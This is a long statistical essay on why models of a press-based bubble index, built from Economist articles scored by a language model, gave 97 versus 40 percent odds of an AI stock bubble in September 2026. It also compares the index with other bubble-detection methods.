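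Memory lowers the probability when a spike is sudden. If the score jumps from average to 3 in one month, the filter's estimate rises by only 1.09 standard deviations and gives 19 percent, while a model without memory still gives 49 percent. Memory therefore helps explain a high headline reading only if the warnings had lasted some time by September 2026. A chart of the monthly scores for that year would show whether they had.

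The same evidence can also enter a model several times within one month. An article that describes wild speculation will usually score high for euphoria too, and a language model that exaggerates one may exaggerate both. Suppose a single score of 2 implies a 50 percent chance that the hidden series is above 1. If a model receives that score five times under five names and treats the errors as independent, the chance rises to 95 percent without any new information. Fitting the final probabilities to known bubbles can correct this overconfidence if there are enough known bubbles.

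### Which causes the coverage confirms

Only the difference in weights has direct support, which comes from Wilkins. The headline model's type implies that it has memory, but memory could explain the gap only if the alternatives have less of it or use it differently. The coverage does not settle whether they do, and it has no information about the three conversions.

None of the three causes tested here can be ruled out, and they could easily have worked together. Conversion alone produced the whole gap only when the steep curve's slope was two and a half times the gentle one's. If the models also use the two sets of weights from the earlier example, which give indices of 1.8 and 3.3, the slopes can be much closer. A slope of 1.44 turns the lower index into 40 percent, and one of 1.96 turns the higher index into 97 percent.

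Grotteria and Othen's article leads with the dynamic factor model, but the press reports give no reason for this. The researchers may have preferred the model for its record on past bubbles, or because it filters out noise. If they chose it before calculating the September readings, the 97 percent is the result of a planned test, but if they chose it afterwards because it gave the most striking number, the headline figure is biased upwards, as the highest of several uncertain estimates usually is.

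The researchers could measure each cause by changing one part of the headline model at a time. They could give it an alternative model's weights, pass its hidden series through the alternative's conversion, or set φ to zero so that nothing carries over between months. If one of these changes lowered the reading from 97 to about 40 percent, that part would be enough to explain the gap.

Even this test might not give each part a single share of the gap, because the effect of one part depends on the others. In the example with slopes of 1.44 and 1.96, switching from equal to unequal weights adds 2.2 to the log-odds with the gentler slope and 2.9 with the steeper one. The weights would account for 56 or 76 percent of the same gap, depending on which part the researchers changed first.

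## Why is even 40 percent far above the historical average?

Whether 40 percent is high depends on what the model usually gives. It would be unusual for a model that has given about 3 percent in most months since 1843 and never more than 45, but routine for one that has averaged 30 percent and passes 40 every few years. The right comparison for each September 2026 reading is therefore the same model's past readings.

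### What the models gave in the past

Press reports include only one earlier estimate, the headline model's 92 percent for the dot-com peak. Techkoll does not give the historical average that the two 40 percent estimates reportedly exceed.

The average can still be estimated roughly. When a logistic curve is fitted to past months in the usual way, its average probability over those months equals the share classed as bubble months. If 300 of 2,000 months were in a bubble, the average is 15 percent. The earlier rough counts for the 22 bubbles would put the average at 26 to 39 percent if the ten countries are counted together, or 2.6 to 3.9 percent if each is counted separately. Forty percent is not far above 39 percent, and "far above" is a poor description even if the average is 26 percent. If the alternative models work this way, the researchers probably counted each country separately or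 treated the bubbles as shorter than the rough counts did.

A model's starting probability determines how much the September articles must have changed its odds. A rise from an average of 10 percent to 40 percent multiplies the odds of a bubble by 6, and a rise to 97 percent multiplies them by about 290.

How rare a 40 percent reading is depends on how much a model's readings vary, as well as on their average. For a model that gives 10 percent every month, a reading of 40 percent would be a record. A model that gives 2 percent in nine months out of ten and 82 percent in the tenth also averages 10 percent, but it exceeds 40 percent in a tenth of all months. The rank of September 2026 among all earlier months would show how rare its reading was, but the press reports do not give that rank for any of the three models.

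The headline model's 97 percent is higher than the 92 percent it gave for the dot-com peak, but it may not be a record, because talk of a bubble can peak after prices do. In *The myth that talking about bubbles prevents bubbles*, Owen Lamont, a former finance professor who manages portfolios at Acadian Asset Management, cites a count by James Mackintosh of *The Wall Street Journal*. It found that journalists' use of the word "bubble" peaked in 2002, two years after internet shares did. The headline model could therefore have given a higher reading in 2001 or 2002 than it did for the dot-com peak.

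Less is known about the alternatives' past peaks. Sputnik describes several of the study's measures as close to or above their dot-com level. If the alternatives are among them, they may also have given only about 40 percent during the dot-com bubble in 2000, which would put 40 percent near the top of their range.

### One series on two scales

The three models use the same articles, so their readings tend to rise together, though each on its own scale. The earlier example of a steep and a gentle curve showed how one index value can give both 97 and 40 percent. The invented example below adds 100 past months to compare each reading with its own model's history.

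| Index | Number of months | Probability on the steep scale | Probability on the gentle scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 1 percent | 7 percent |
| 1 | 30 | 5 percent | 11 percent |
| 2 | 15 | 32 percent | 18 percent |
| 3 | 5 | 80 percent | 28 percent |
| **Average of the 100 past months** | | **11 percent** | **11 percent** |
| 4 (the new month) | 1 | 97 percent | 40 percent |

Both scales are logistic curves, one with an intercept of −5 and a slope of 2.12, and the other with an intercept of −2.64 and a slope of 0.56. They have the same average, and the new month is higher than any earlier month on both. The month is therefore exceptional in both models, although one gives it 97 percent odds and the other about 40 percent.

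A gentle scale makes sense if the index is a weak guide to bubbles, because it keeps every reading fairly close to the average. The historical record can help decide between the gentle and steep scales. About four of the five past months with an index of 3 should have been bubble months on the steep scale, compared with one or two on the gentle scale. But if those five months were consecutive and belonged to the same boom, they would count as one observation.

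### Shared articles mean shared errors

The three high readings are not independent evidence of a bubble, because one error could raise them all. Suppose the language model exaggerates the speculation in articles about AI, and an accurate index for the new month would have been 3 instead of 4. The correct readings from the two models would then be 80 and 28 percent. Comparing the models would not reveal the mistake, because both readings would be too high.

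Suppose each of three models gives a false alarm in one normal month out of 20. If their errors were independent, all three would give a false alarm together in one normal month out of 8,000. If every error came from the articles they share, all three would do so in one out of 20. The study's models weight the scores differently, so their rate should fall between these extremes, probably much nearer to one in 20.

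A different newspaper would provide better confirmation. *Speculation in the United Kingdom, 1785‒2019* (Quinn, Turner and Walker, 2026) builds a monthly speculation index from business and financial reporting in *The Times*, but the index stops before the AI boom. Extending it to September 2026 would show whether journalists at *The Economist* were unusually worried, although they probably talk to many of the same bankers and analysts as journalists at *The Times*.

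Their results also complicate the idea of a model's "own past". They find four distinct epochs of speculation in Britain, and stock market returns and economic growth were higher in the epochs with high speculation. Suppose an index averages 20 in one epoch and 30 in a second of equal length, with a standard deviation of 5 within each. A reading of 32 in the second epoch is about one standard deviation above the average of the whole record, but only 0.4 above the average of its own epoch. How extreme 2026 looks could therefore depend on whether the researchers compared it with all 170 years or with recent decades.

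### The press cries wolf

In the *Financial Times* passage that Roush quotes, Nangle writes that financial journalists warned of bubbles in every month of the 170 years. Their articles implied an average six-month crash risk of 20 percent, about three and a half times the actual rate of 5.7 percent.

The 5.7 percent figure also gives a rough count of the crashes. There are 340 half-years in 170 years, and 5.7 percent of 340 is about 19, or one major crash about every nine years.

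The press always carries warnings of a crash, so their presence is useless as a signal. The level of risk they imply is not much better, since it never fell below 12 percent. An investor who stayed out of the market whenever the press implied a crash risk above 10 percent would have stayed out since the 1840s.

Changes in the level can still be informative. If journalists always exaggerate the odds of a crash by the same factor, readers can correct for it. The odds at 20 percent are about four times the odds at 5.7 percent, so dividing the press's odds by four turns an implied probability of 12 percent into about 3 percent, 20 percent into about 6, and 40 percent into about 14. A 14 percent chance of a crash within six months is more than double the usual chance, though a crash remains unlikely.

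The researchers apply the same reasoning to bubbles. Wilkins quotes them as writing that a bubble is much more likely when the intensity of reporting "rises well above its own history".

This works only if the exaggeration has stayed roughly constant, and it may not have. Many journalists who missed the signs before 2008 had good reason to be quicker with warnings afterwards, and online publishing rewards alarming headlines. If exaggeration has grown, warnings in 2026 would be stronger than the historical average even with no more speculation than usual.

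### Why the crash figures do not shrink the bubble odds

The same correction, dividing by three and a half, would be wrong for the bubble readings of 97 and 40 percent, because the crash figures measure the accuracy of a different forecast.

Since a bubble can last for years before a crash, even a model that identified bubbles perfectly would be poor at forecasting crashes. If a bubble lasted 36 months and ended in a crash, the model would correctly give a bubble probability of 100 percent in every month, but a crash would follow within six months in only the last six, or 17 percent. Someone who judged the model by its crash record would wrongly conclude that it exaggerated the probability of a bubble sixfold.

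Dividing would also risk correcting the same error twice. If the researchers fitted their models to past bubble and normal months, the models already allow for journalists' usual level of alarm. If every article in the archive had scored ten points higher for worry, the fitted curve would shift by ten points and the probabilities would stay the same.

Goetzmann, Manninen and Tyler, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *How frequent are price bubbles?*, define a bubble as a large boom followed by a crash that reverses the earlier gains. They find that such bubbles were extremely rare in the United States between 1792 and 2024. Booms did not reliably predict crashes, but they predicted larger swings in both directions. Under that definition the historical average would be very low, so a 40 percent probability would be an even more striking claim, and a model fitted to 22 cases that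 meet a looser definition cannot support it.

### Has a crash always followed a reading above 40 to 50 percent?

A crash reportedly followed whenever the bubble index passed 40 to 50 percent, which seems to make even the lower readings alarming. However, it is unclear which series this rule describes. Sputnik mentions it right after the figures for implied crash risk, as an example of an informative change in the strength of warnings.

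If "bubble index" means the crash probability implied by the articles, the threshold is two to two and a half times the average of 20 percent. The September 2026 readings of 97 and 40 percent would not show whether the index had passed it, because they measure something else. If the term means a model's bubble probability, September was far above the threshold in the headline model and about at the threshold in an alternative model.

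A perfect record also means little without the number of cases. If a crash followed three times out of three, the true rate could be as low as 37 percent, because three crashes in a row would happen one time in 20 at that rate. Ten out of ten would be much stronger evidence, but by the same standard the true rate could still be as low as 74 percent.

The time allowed for the crash matters as much. At a steady 5.7 percent per half-year, the chance of at least one crash is 21 percent within two years and 69 percent within ten. Luck alone would therefore produce three successes out of three about 1 time in 110 with two years allowed, but about a third of the time with ten.

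Researchers can also find a threshold with a perfect record by choosing it after the crashes have happened. If the highest readings in an archive came before crashes, there is always some level above which every reading preceded a crash. Where the threshold falls between 40 and 50 percent may therefore matter. If one false alarm peaked at 45 percent, a threshold of 50 would have a perfect record but a threshold of 40 would not. That difference would decide whether the rule applied to the two alternative models.

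### Do journalists warn about bubbles while they last?

A bubble index built from the press can work only if journalists write differently during bubbles. A large study by Robin Greenwood of Harvard Business School and Christian Stolborg of Copenhagen Business School seems to suggest that they rarely do. It covered 5,306 cases over 43 years in which a single company's shares soared and then collapsed. According to *Fewer bubble warnings mean greater danger* (Powell, 2026), each share had doubled in the previous year, was still rising, and cost more than five times the company's sales or book value per share. It then lost at least half its value within two years.

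Fewer than 10 percent of press articles about these companies used words such as "bubble" or "overvalued", and that proportion did not rise after the crash began. Press attention roughly doubled in the three months before Yahoo's shares peaked, but journalists showed little sign of recognizing a bubble. GameStop was an exception, as journalists wrote of a "mania" while the video game retailer's shares were soaring in 2021. Professional analysts were no more cautious, and only 7 percent of their forecasts at the peak predicted a loss over the following year.

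Lamont argues that people in a bubble usually discuss it at length. In 1929 *The New York Times* reported warnings of a "speculative mania", and in early 1999 it reported that Bill Gates was bewildered by internet share prices. Mackintosh counted almost 6,000 uses of the word "bubble" by journalists that year. Lamont's rule of thumb is that anyone who has to ask whether they are in a bubble is probably in one, or close to it. In early 2026 he thought US shares had not yet reached that point, but he has since put the probability of a bubble at 70 percent, according to 中财网.

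The two sets of findings mostly measure different things. Lamont notes that Greenwood and Stolborg study individual stocks. An article about Yahoo's new advertising contract may contain no warning even when a column in the same newspaper calls the whole stock market a bubble. The figures are also compatible because one is a percentage of articles and the other is a count of mentions. If journalists wrote 100,000 articles about stocks in a year and 6 percent of them used the word "bubble" once, there would be 6,000 mentions.

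The two findings are harder to reconcile after the peak. Mackintosh's count kept rising until 2002, while Greenwood and Stolborg found no increase in the share of articles with warnings. Again, the difference may come from what the articles are about. After a crash, journalists can write many general articles about the burst bubble while their reports on each company cover only its losses.

The finding does not establish Powell's conclusion that fewer warnings mean greater danger. Testing that would require comparing soaring shares that crashed with soaring shares that did not. Greenwood and Stolborg made this comparison for analysts' forecasts of long-term earnings growth and found that a one-standard-deviation rise in the forecasts raised the chance of a crash from 67 to 75 percent. Powell reports no similar result for press warnings. Warnings would be rare but still a sign of danger if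 they appeared in 8 percent of articles about shares that crashed and only 2 percent of articles about shares that did not.

The bubble index is closer to Lamont's evidence, since *The Economist* writes about whole markets as well as single companies. Lamont points out that people in 1929 argued constantly about speculation but rarely called it a "bubble", so a search for that word would miss most of the argument. The index uses a language model, which can give a high score to an article about a "speculative orgy" even if it never uses the word "bubble".

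## How well has the index picked out past bubbles, and does that favour one model?

The researchers compared the index's values in past bubble months with those in normal months. According to Techkoll, the bubble month had the higher value in 74 percent of the comparisons, and in 94 percent of those for the dot-com bubble. The researchers also tested whether the index helped to forecast Nasdaq returns. The results suggest that the index contains information about bubbles, but neither test shows whether 97 or 40 percent is the better estimate for a particular month.

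Press reports attribute all these results to "the index". They do not say which of the three models produced the results, or whether the researchers tested the index on bubbles they had not used to build it.

### What the 74 and 94 percent measure

Statisticians call this kind of figure an AUC, short for "area under the curve". If every bubble month is paired with every normal month, the AUC is the share of pairs in which the bubble month has the higher index. For example, if two bubble months have values of 60 and 40, and three normal months have 50, 30 and 20, there are six pairs. The 60 is higher than all three normal values and the 40 is higher than two, so the AUC is five out of six, or 83 percent. An index with no information about bubbles would score about 50 percent, and a perfect one would score 100 percent.

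At 74 percent, a bubble month ranks below 26 percent of normal months on average. If a tenth of the archive's roughly 2,040 months were bubble months, about 480 normal months would rank above a typical bubble month. About 110 would rank above a typical month of the dot-com bubble.

24 Канал repeated Wilkins's mistake of presenting the 94 percent as the probability of a bubble. An AUC describes how a whole group of months ranks, not any single month. In the small example, you can't work out from the AUC of 83 percent how likely a bubble is in the month with a value of 60.

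中财网 wrote that the index caught the signal in 74 percent of bubble periods. That would be a hit rate, which depends on how high the index must rise to count as an alarm. If the index follows a bell curve with the same spread in bubble and normal months, and has an AUC of 74 percent, catching 74 percent of bubble months requires an alarm level so low that two in five normal months also set it off. If a tenth of all months were in bubbles, that would mean about 150 correct alarms and 730 false ones.

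### How much the AUC figures prove

With only 22 bubbles, the true AUC could plausibly be anywhere from about 64 to 82 percent. The average of 74 percent could also come from very different results for individual bubbles, such as 94 percent for eleven of them and 54 percent, barely better than chance, for the other eleven.

The 94 percent is relevant to AI only if the AI boom resembles the dot-com boom. There are good reasons to think it does, since both involved a new technology and mainly American shares. But the dot-com bubble is only one episode, however many pairs of months it supplies, and the language model's hindsight may have inflated its scores.

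The figures would also be too high if the researchers chose the weights to fit the same 22 bubbles. Even if the five scores were pure noise, the weights that best separated those bubbles from normal months would give an AUC of about 63 percent on them and about 50 percent on new ones. Researchers can avoid this by fitting the model to 21 bubbles, testing it on the one left out, and repeating this for each bubble. Leaving out random months would not work, because the months on either side would contain most of the same information.

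The headline model's ranking of months may be less exposed to this problem than the ranking of a model whose weights researchers fitted to the list of bubbles. A standard dynamic factor model gets its weights from how the scores move together, without using such a list. It is unclear whether either alternative model was fitted to the list. The headline model's probabilities do not share this advantage, because researchers normally need a list of bubbles to convert an index into probabilities.

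### The Nasdaq forecasts

Nasdaq returns were weaker in the 12 to 24 months after the index was high. 中财网 also reports that the index reduced the error in 12-month return forecasts by 11 percent, but does not say what forecast the researchers compared it with.

If the index had measured only risk, higher values should have come before higher returns on average, because investors usually demand higher returns to hold risky shares. Lower returns fit better with overpriced shares, but they may still be positive, for example 5 percent a year instead of 12.

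The test covers much less history than the 170-year archive. The Nasdaq index has existed only since 1971, according to MarketWatch's *Has the tech bubble burst?* (2026). If the researchers stopped at 2013, they had 42 separate 12-month periods and 21 separate 24-month periods. They could have started a new period every month, but this would add little information because the periods would overlap, and a collapse in one month would appear in 12 of the 12-month returns.

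With so few separate periods, one crash can produce most of the result. Forecasters usually square their errors and add them up, so 42 yearly forecasts with a typical error of 25 percentage points would give a total of 26,250. If the index cut the error in one disastrous year from 60 points to 25, the total would fall by 2,975, or 11 percent. If the reported 11 percent refers to the typical error and not its square, two such years would be enough to produce it.

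How well the index performs also depends on the benchmark. The simplest benchmark is a forecast that next year's return will equal the historical average. One that also uses the ratio of share prices to earnings is harder to beat. Journalists tend to warn about bubbles when that ratio is high, so an index based on *The Economist* could beat the historical average without improving on a forecast that uses the ratio.

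Even a strong result would not help to choose between 97 and 40 percent. Forecasters estimate from past data how far returns fall when the index rises, so the index's scale doesn't affect their forecasts. If returns were 5 points lower for every 10-point rise in one index, they would be 5 points lower for every 20-point rise in a copy with doubled values.

### What the AUC implies about a 97 percent reading

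An AUC depends only on how a model ranks the months, so a model can rank them well and still give probabilities that are far too high or too low. But with some assumptions, the AUC shows how unusual a month must be to justify a given probability.

The calculation below does not come from the study. It assumes that 10 percent of months belong to bubbles, and that the index follows a bell curve with the same standard deviation in bubble and normal months. The AUC then fixes the distance d between the averages of the two groups, in standard deviations:

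AUC = Φ(d/√2)

Here Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. An AUC of 74 percent gives a d of 0.91, and one of 94 percent gives 2.20. The earlier formula, log-odds of p = starting log-odds + d × z − d²/2, gives the index value z needed for each probability p.

A probability of 10 percent, the starting point, is −2.2 in log-odds, and 40 percent is −0.4. With a d of 0.91, reaching 40 percent requires −0.4 = −2.2 + 0.91 × z − 0.41, so z is 2.4.

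| AUC | Index needed for 40 percent | Index needed for 97 percent |
|---|---|---|
| 74 percent | 2.4 | 6.7 |
| 94 percent | 1.9 | 3.7 |

The index values are standard deviations above the average normal month. With an AUC of 74 percent, a 40 percent chance of a bubble requires a value of 2.4. About one bubble month in 15 would reach that, so the result would be rare but realistic. A 97 percent chance requires a value of 6.7, which would occur less than once in 200 million bubble months. Even a value of 4, which would probably not occur once in 170 years, would give only a 74 percent chance. With an AUC of 94 percent, a 97 percent chance becomes realistic because it requires a value of only 3.7, which about one bubble month in 14 would reach.

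If 74 percent describes how well the headline model separates bubbles from normal months, its 97 percent estimate is probably overconfident. If the index can detect an AI bubble as well as it detected the dot-com bubble, 97 percent could be reasonable, but only if September's reading was extreme. Under these assumptions, a reading less than 3.4 standard deviations above normal could not justify 97 percent, whatever the index's AUC.

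A different share of bubble months would change the figures but not the conclusion. If 26 percent of months were in bubbles, an index with an AUC of 74 percent would still need a value of 5.4 to give a 97 percent chance of a bubble.

The assumption of equal spread matters much more. Some bubbles may get far more press coverage than others, which would make the index vary more in bubble months. If its standard deviation were twice as large in those months, with the same AUC of 74 percent, the value needed for 97 percent would fall from 6.7 to 3.8, while the value needed for 40 percent would fall only from 2.4 to 2.3. The case against the 97 percent reading therefore depends heavily on the shape of the curve at its far end, where there are very few months to check it against.

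Normal months may also have extreme values more often than a bell curve predicts. A banking panic or a stock market boom that ends well could fill the press with talk of speculation. If one normal month in 50 looked like a bubble month, no index value could raise the odds of a bubble by more than a factor of 50. Starting from 10 percent, the highest possible probability would be 85 percent. Reaching 97 percent would require such months to be rarer than one in 290, or about six in all the normal months of the archive.

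### Why 22 bubbles can barely test a 97 percent probability

Booms often end well. Goetzmann (2015), in *Bubble Investing*, studied stock markets around the world since the start of the twentieth century. Markets that doubled in a single year, after inflation, had a 6.9 percent chance of halving in the following year and a 17.2 percent chance of doing so within five years. He warns that looking only at booms that ended in crashes makes the bad outcomes stand out, and that bubbles are too rare to give a large sample.

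His figures show how an index could have an excellent AUC and still give poor probabilities. Of 1,000 months, for example, 17 might belong to booms that end in a crash, 83 to booms that end well and 900 to calm periods. An index that was high in every boom and low in every calm period, but no higher in the booms that crashed, would have an AUC of 96 percent. Yet only 17 percent of the months with a high index would belong to a boom that crashed, so reading the AUC as the probability of a crash would overstate it by 79 percentage points.

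To check whether a 97 percent reading is well calibrated, researchers would need to find every separate episode in which the model gave about 97 percent and count how many were bubbles. They cannot do this with the list of 22 bubbles, because it leaves out the false alarms.

Even 22 such episodes would not be enough to confirm a 97 percent rate. If all 22 were bubbles, the true rate could still be as low as 87 percent, since 22 in a row would happen one time in 20 at that rate. Telling 97 percent from 90 reliably would take about 100 episodes, with 3 false alarms expected at the higher rate and 10 at the lower. At the study's rate of 22 bubbles in 170 years, 100 bubbles would take about 770 years. There may be very few past readings near 97 percent, since the headline model gave only 92 percent at the dot-com peak, according to Sputnik.

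The 40 percent readings are also hard to check. If a well-calibrated model gave 40 percent odds in ten separate episodes, anywhere from two to seven bubbles would be unsurprising. A model that gave 40 percent when the true odds were 25 or 60 percent could easily produce a count in the same range.

The researchers could still compare the models by scoring their probabilities on past episodes. A common method counts a bubble as 1 and a normal period as 0, then squares the difference between the probability and the outcome, so lower scores are better. In a bubble, a 97 percent reading scores 0.001 and a 40 percent reading scores 0.36. In a normal period, they score 0.94 and 0.16. If the models disagreed as they did in September 2026 over many episodes, the 97 percent model would have the better average if more than 68.5 percent of those episodes were bubbles. Press reports mention no such comparison,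 and the archive may contain only a few episodes like this.

### Averaging the three readings

No track record favours one of the three models over the others, so it is natural to combine them, though the several ways of doing so give very different answers.

| Method | Combined probability |
|---|---|
| Median | 40 percent |
| Mean | 59 percent |
| Mean in log-odds | 71 percent |

The median is the middle reading, so it would still be 40 percent if the headline model had given 60 or 99.9. The mean is right for someone who thinks exactly one of the models is correct and has no idea which. Averaging in log-odds gives more influence to confident models, because a step from 90 to 97 percent counts more than four times as much as a step from 50 to 57.

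All three methods also depend on how many models the researchers happened to run. If the two alternatives are nearly the same, it may be fairer to count them as one. The ordinary mean of 97 and 40 percent is then 68.5 percent, and the log-odds mean is 82 percent. If the researchers had run a third alternative that also gave 40 percent, the ordinary mean of the four readings would have been 54 percent.

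Multiplying the models' evidence together would be a mistake, because the models share their articles. With a starting probability of 10 percent, it would put the chance of a bubble at 99.9 percent, higher than any of the models gave.

Weighting the models by past accuracy would be better than weighting them equally. A reader who gave the headline model four times the combined weight of the two alternatives would get a weighted mean of 86 percent, and a reader who reversed those weights would get 51 percent. The published results give little reason to prefer either weighting.

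### Does the fall in AI shares settle it?

AI shares fell sharply after the September reading. On 30 October the Nasdaq lost 748 points, or 2.9 percent, according to MarketWatch. By 27 November Nvidia's shares were about 48 percent below their peak, as 中财网 reported.

MarketWatch reports that 42 of the Nasdaq's 50 largest one-day falls since 1971 happened during bear markets, which are long and large declines in share prices. This may be a reason to expect further losses, but a bear market can happen without a bubble. Rising interest rates or a recession can cause a bear market even if shares were reasonably priced. New limits on building data centres could also lower AI companies' expected profits, and therefore their share prices, whether or not there had been a bubble.

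A fall like this is consistent with all three September readings. If the chance of such a fall within three months is 30 percent in a bubble and 10 percent otherwise, the headline model implies a 29 percent chance of the fall and the alternatives imply 18 percent. Someone who considered the headline model and an alternative equally credible before the fall should afterwards give the headline model a 62 percent chance of being the better guide, up from 50 percent. This small change depends on the 30 and 10 percent figures, which are invented.

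If share prices had kept rising, that would not have refuted the headline model either. Klement argues in *If people talk about a bubble, it’s unlikely to crash soon* that even an investor who is certain of a bubble should not expect a drastic fall soon. Higher readings for October or November would also add little evidence, because journalists write more about bubbles when prices are falling, and the fall itself could raise the index.

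Economists may eventually agree on whether September 2026 was part of a bubble, but even that would test the models unevenly. If it was, the result would favour the headline model by only 2.4 to 1, because that model put the probability of a bubble at 97 percent and the alternatives put it at 40 percent. If it was not, the result would favour the alternatives by 20 to 1, because they put the probability of no bubble at 60 percent and the headline model put it at 3 percent.

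## Do other measures of a bubble depend as much on how they are set up?

Other bubble measures can help us judge the gap between 97 and 40 percent. If their results also vary widely when researchers change a setting, a gap this large is normal in bubble research.

### Price run-ups

The economist Eugene Fama doubts that bubbles exist. He defines a bubble as an irrational rise in prices that implies a predictable fall, and argues that shares do not earn unusually low returns after their prices rise sharply. Greenwood, Shleifer and You tested this claim on US industries from 1926 to 2014 in *Bubbles for Fama* (2018).

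They sorted listed companies into 48 industries and calculated each industry's return over the previous two years. They recorded a run-up the first time an industry had gained at least 100 percent, both in absolute terms and relative to the market. To exclude recoveries from a slump, they also required a large gain over five years. Then they followed the industry for two more years and counted a crash if it fell at least 40 percent from any point in that time. The crash probability is the share of run-ups followed by a crash.

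Forty run-ups meet the rule, and 21 of them, or 53 percent, crashed. The crash rate in an ordinary two-year period is 14 percent. Fama was still right about average returns, which were zero over the two years after a run-up, because the 19 industries that did not crash gained another 46 percent on average. Even the industries that did crash rose another 30 percent beforehand, so an investor who sold at the first signal often missed a large gain.

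The researchers repeated the count with other thresholds, and with industry sectors in 38 other countries from 1987 to 2012.

| Minimum gain over two years | US run-ups | US crash rate | International run-ups | International crash rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | 168 | 20 percent | 237 | 36 percent |
| 75 percent | 77 | 36 percent | 153 | 42 percent |
| 100 percent | 40 | 53 percent | 107 | 50 percent |
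| 125 percent | 21 | 76 percent | 74 | 53 percent |
| 150 percent | 15 | 80 percent | 51 | 67 percent |

The threshold changes the answer more than any other choice. A US industry that has gained 160 percent meets the threshold in every row, so an analyst could truthfully quote any of the table's crash rates, from 20 to 80 percent. The bottom row contains the most similar cases, but only 15 of them, 12 of which crashed. The true rate could be anywhere from about 52 to 96 percent, and that range assumes the cases are independent, which many are not. Four of the 40 run-ups in the main sample are computer and electronics industries in the dot-com bubble, and another four belong to the boom of 1928 and 1929.

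The definition of a crash matters much less. Based on the largest fall after each of the 40 run-ups, a cut-off of 30 percent would raise the number of crashes from 21 to 22, and one of 50 percent would lower it to 18. The crash rate would stay between 45 and 55 percent.

The same threshold can also give two different crash rates. At a gain of 100 percent relative to the market, Greenwood and colleagues' table shows a crash rate of 53 percent, but their smooth curve of crash rates against past relative gains shows about 35 percent. They explain that the table, unlike the curve, also requires an absolute gain of 100 percent.

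State Street Associates uses Greenwood's research to forecast crashes in the whole US market. In June 2024 it put the chance of a 40 percent fall within two years at 18 percent, below its five-year average of 26 percent, according to investingLive's *Probability of a US stock market crash is below-average* (2024). Much of the rise in AI shares came after that forecast.

The method suits the AI boom poorly, as a rough calculation for October 2026 shows. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Polymarket puts a 6% chance on the AI bubble bursting this year* (2026) lists the Nasdaq 100, an index of large and mostly technology companies, at about 30,900 and the broader S&P 500 at about 7,800. Two years earlier they were at about 20,300 and 5,800, so they had gained roughly 52 and 35 percent before dividends. The Nasdaq 100 had therefore beaten the market by only 17 percentage points, too little to meet even the lowest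 threshold in the table.

A basket of chip makers alone might have risen enough relative to the market to pass the test. But AI companies now make up so much of the market that a rise in their shares also lifts the benchmark, making it harder for them to outperform it. The analyst's choice of basket could therefore determine whether the method indicates a bubble risk.

### Explosive prices

A run-up study ignores the path that prices took. The test by Phillips, Shi and Yu, which Saadaoui and his co-authors used to date US bubbles, looks for a valuation that grows faster than a random walk allows. In a random walk, each month's value is last month's value plus an unpredictable change. The full regression, as Atsiwo (2025), in *A Three-Step Machine Learning Approach to Predict Market Bubbles with Financial News*, sets it out, is in slightly simpler notation:

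Δy(t) = α + β × y(t−1) + φ(1) × Δy(t−1) + … + φ(k) × Δy(t−k) + ε(t)

Here Δy(t) is the change in the valuation in month t, α is a constant and ε(t) is noise. The coefficient β equals ρ − 1, with ρ taken from the simpler version of the test given earlier, so β is zero for a random walk and above zero for explosive growth. The φ terms allow for momentum, where one month's change tends to affect the next, and k is the number of past changes, or lags, in the equation.

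To test September 2026 for a bubble, an economist fits the equation to a window of months ending in September and divides the estimate of β by its standard error. She repeats this for every starting month that leaves a window of at least some minimum length, and keeps the largest result. The largest of several hundred results is often high by chance, so she runs the same search on simulated random walks to find out how large a result chance can produce. A month counts as part of a bubble if its result is above that size, called the critical value. An earlier version of the test always started the window at the beginning of the data, and according to Atsiwo it could not detect more than one bubble.

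The minimum window usually depends on the length of the data. Phillips, Shi and Yu suggest setting it to a fraction of the series equal to 0.01 + 1.8/√T, where T is the number of months. This gives a minimum of 67 months for a series as long as Atsiwo's (1,003 months) and 21 months for a ten-year series. By September 2026, only 46 months had passed since the release of ChatGPT, a common starting point for the AI boom. In the long series, every window ending that month would include at least 21 months from before the boom, which could hide a recent acceleration. The ten-year series allows windows that fall entirely within the boom, but an estimate from 21 months is very uncertain.

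Lags create a similar trade-off. Suppose a rise of 4 points in one month tends to bring a further 2 points the next month, then 1, then 0.5, and so on. The total rise levels off at 8 points, so the growth is not explosive. In an equation without lags, this momentum can look like explosive growth, while one lag with a φ of 0.5 accounts for it. But too many lags leave too little data. With 12 lags, a 21-month window leaves 8 usable observations, too few to estimate the equation's 14 coefficients.

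The valuation measure probably matters most, because it changes what the economist is testing. If a company's share price climbs from $100 to $300 while its annual dividend climbs from $2 to $6, the price may look explosive, but the price-dividend ratio stays at 50. The ratio can also mislead, because it doubles when a company halves its dividend to pay for data centres, even if its share price doesn't change. In *Bubbles Talk*, Chen, Bredin and Potì (2023) object that such ratios mostly reflect past profits, while prices depend on future ones, and that economists have no agreed way to measure what shares are really worth.

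A high valuation is not enough for the test to find a bubble. In August 2026 the ratio of US share prices to their average inflation-adjusted earnings over ten years was 41, according to Advisor Perspectives (2026). Its long-run average is about 17, and its peak in December 1999 was 44. If the ratio had climbed from, say, 29 to 41 in equal monthly steps, β would be about zero. If each step had been 5 percent larger than the one before, β would be positive, even though the ratio still ended at 41.

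Saadaoui's data end in 2023 and Atsiwo's in July of that year, so both cover only the first months of the AI boom. The test may also give little warning. Cao, Shao and colleagues (2025) report in *Identifying and Quantifying Financial Bubbles with the Hyped Log-Periodic Power Law Model* that in the US data it typically starts to react two to three months before a collapse.

### Text models that learn from price tests

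Other researchers have also turned news into bubble signals. Chen and colleagues start from theories of how bubbles form and choose seven features of market news to match them:

- the amount of coverage
- its average tone
- how much the tone varies between articles
- how far articles concentrate on the same topics
- talk of risk
- talk of opportunity
- talk of bubbles

They use entropy to measure how concentrated the topics are. Entropy is zero if every article covers the same topic and rises as coverage spreads out. Four equally common topics give an entropy of 1.39. If one of them takes 70 percent of the articles and the others 10 percent each, the entropy falls to 0.94. A magazine that wrote about little except AI would have low entropy even if all its articles were calm.

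Next, they use the features, along with ordinary financial and economic indicators, to predict several measures of how bubble-like the market is. Most of the features helped, and models that included them forecast better on new data than models without them. They also use the features to estimate the probability that a bubble signal from another method will prove right.

Theory does not always determine whether a feature should count for or against a bubble. In some theories, disagreement between investors feeds a bubble, because optimists push up the price while pessimists find it hard to bet against them. But several studies that Chen and colleagues review link disagreement to lower returns later, and prices normally rise while a bubble is growing. Two researchers could therefore give the same feature opposite signs.

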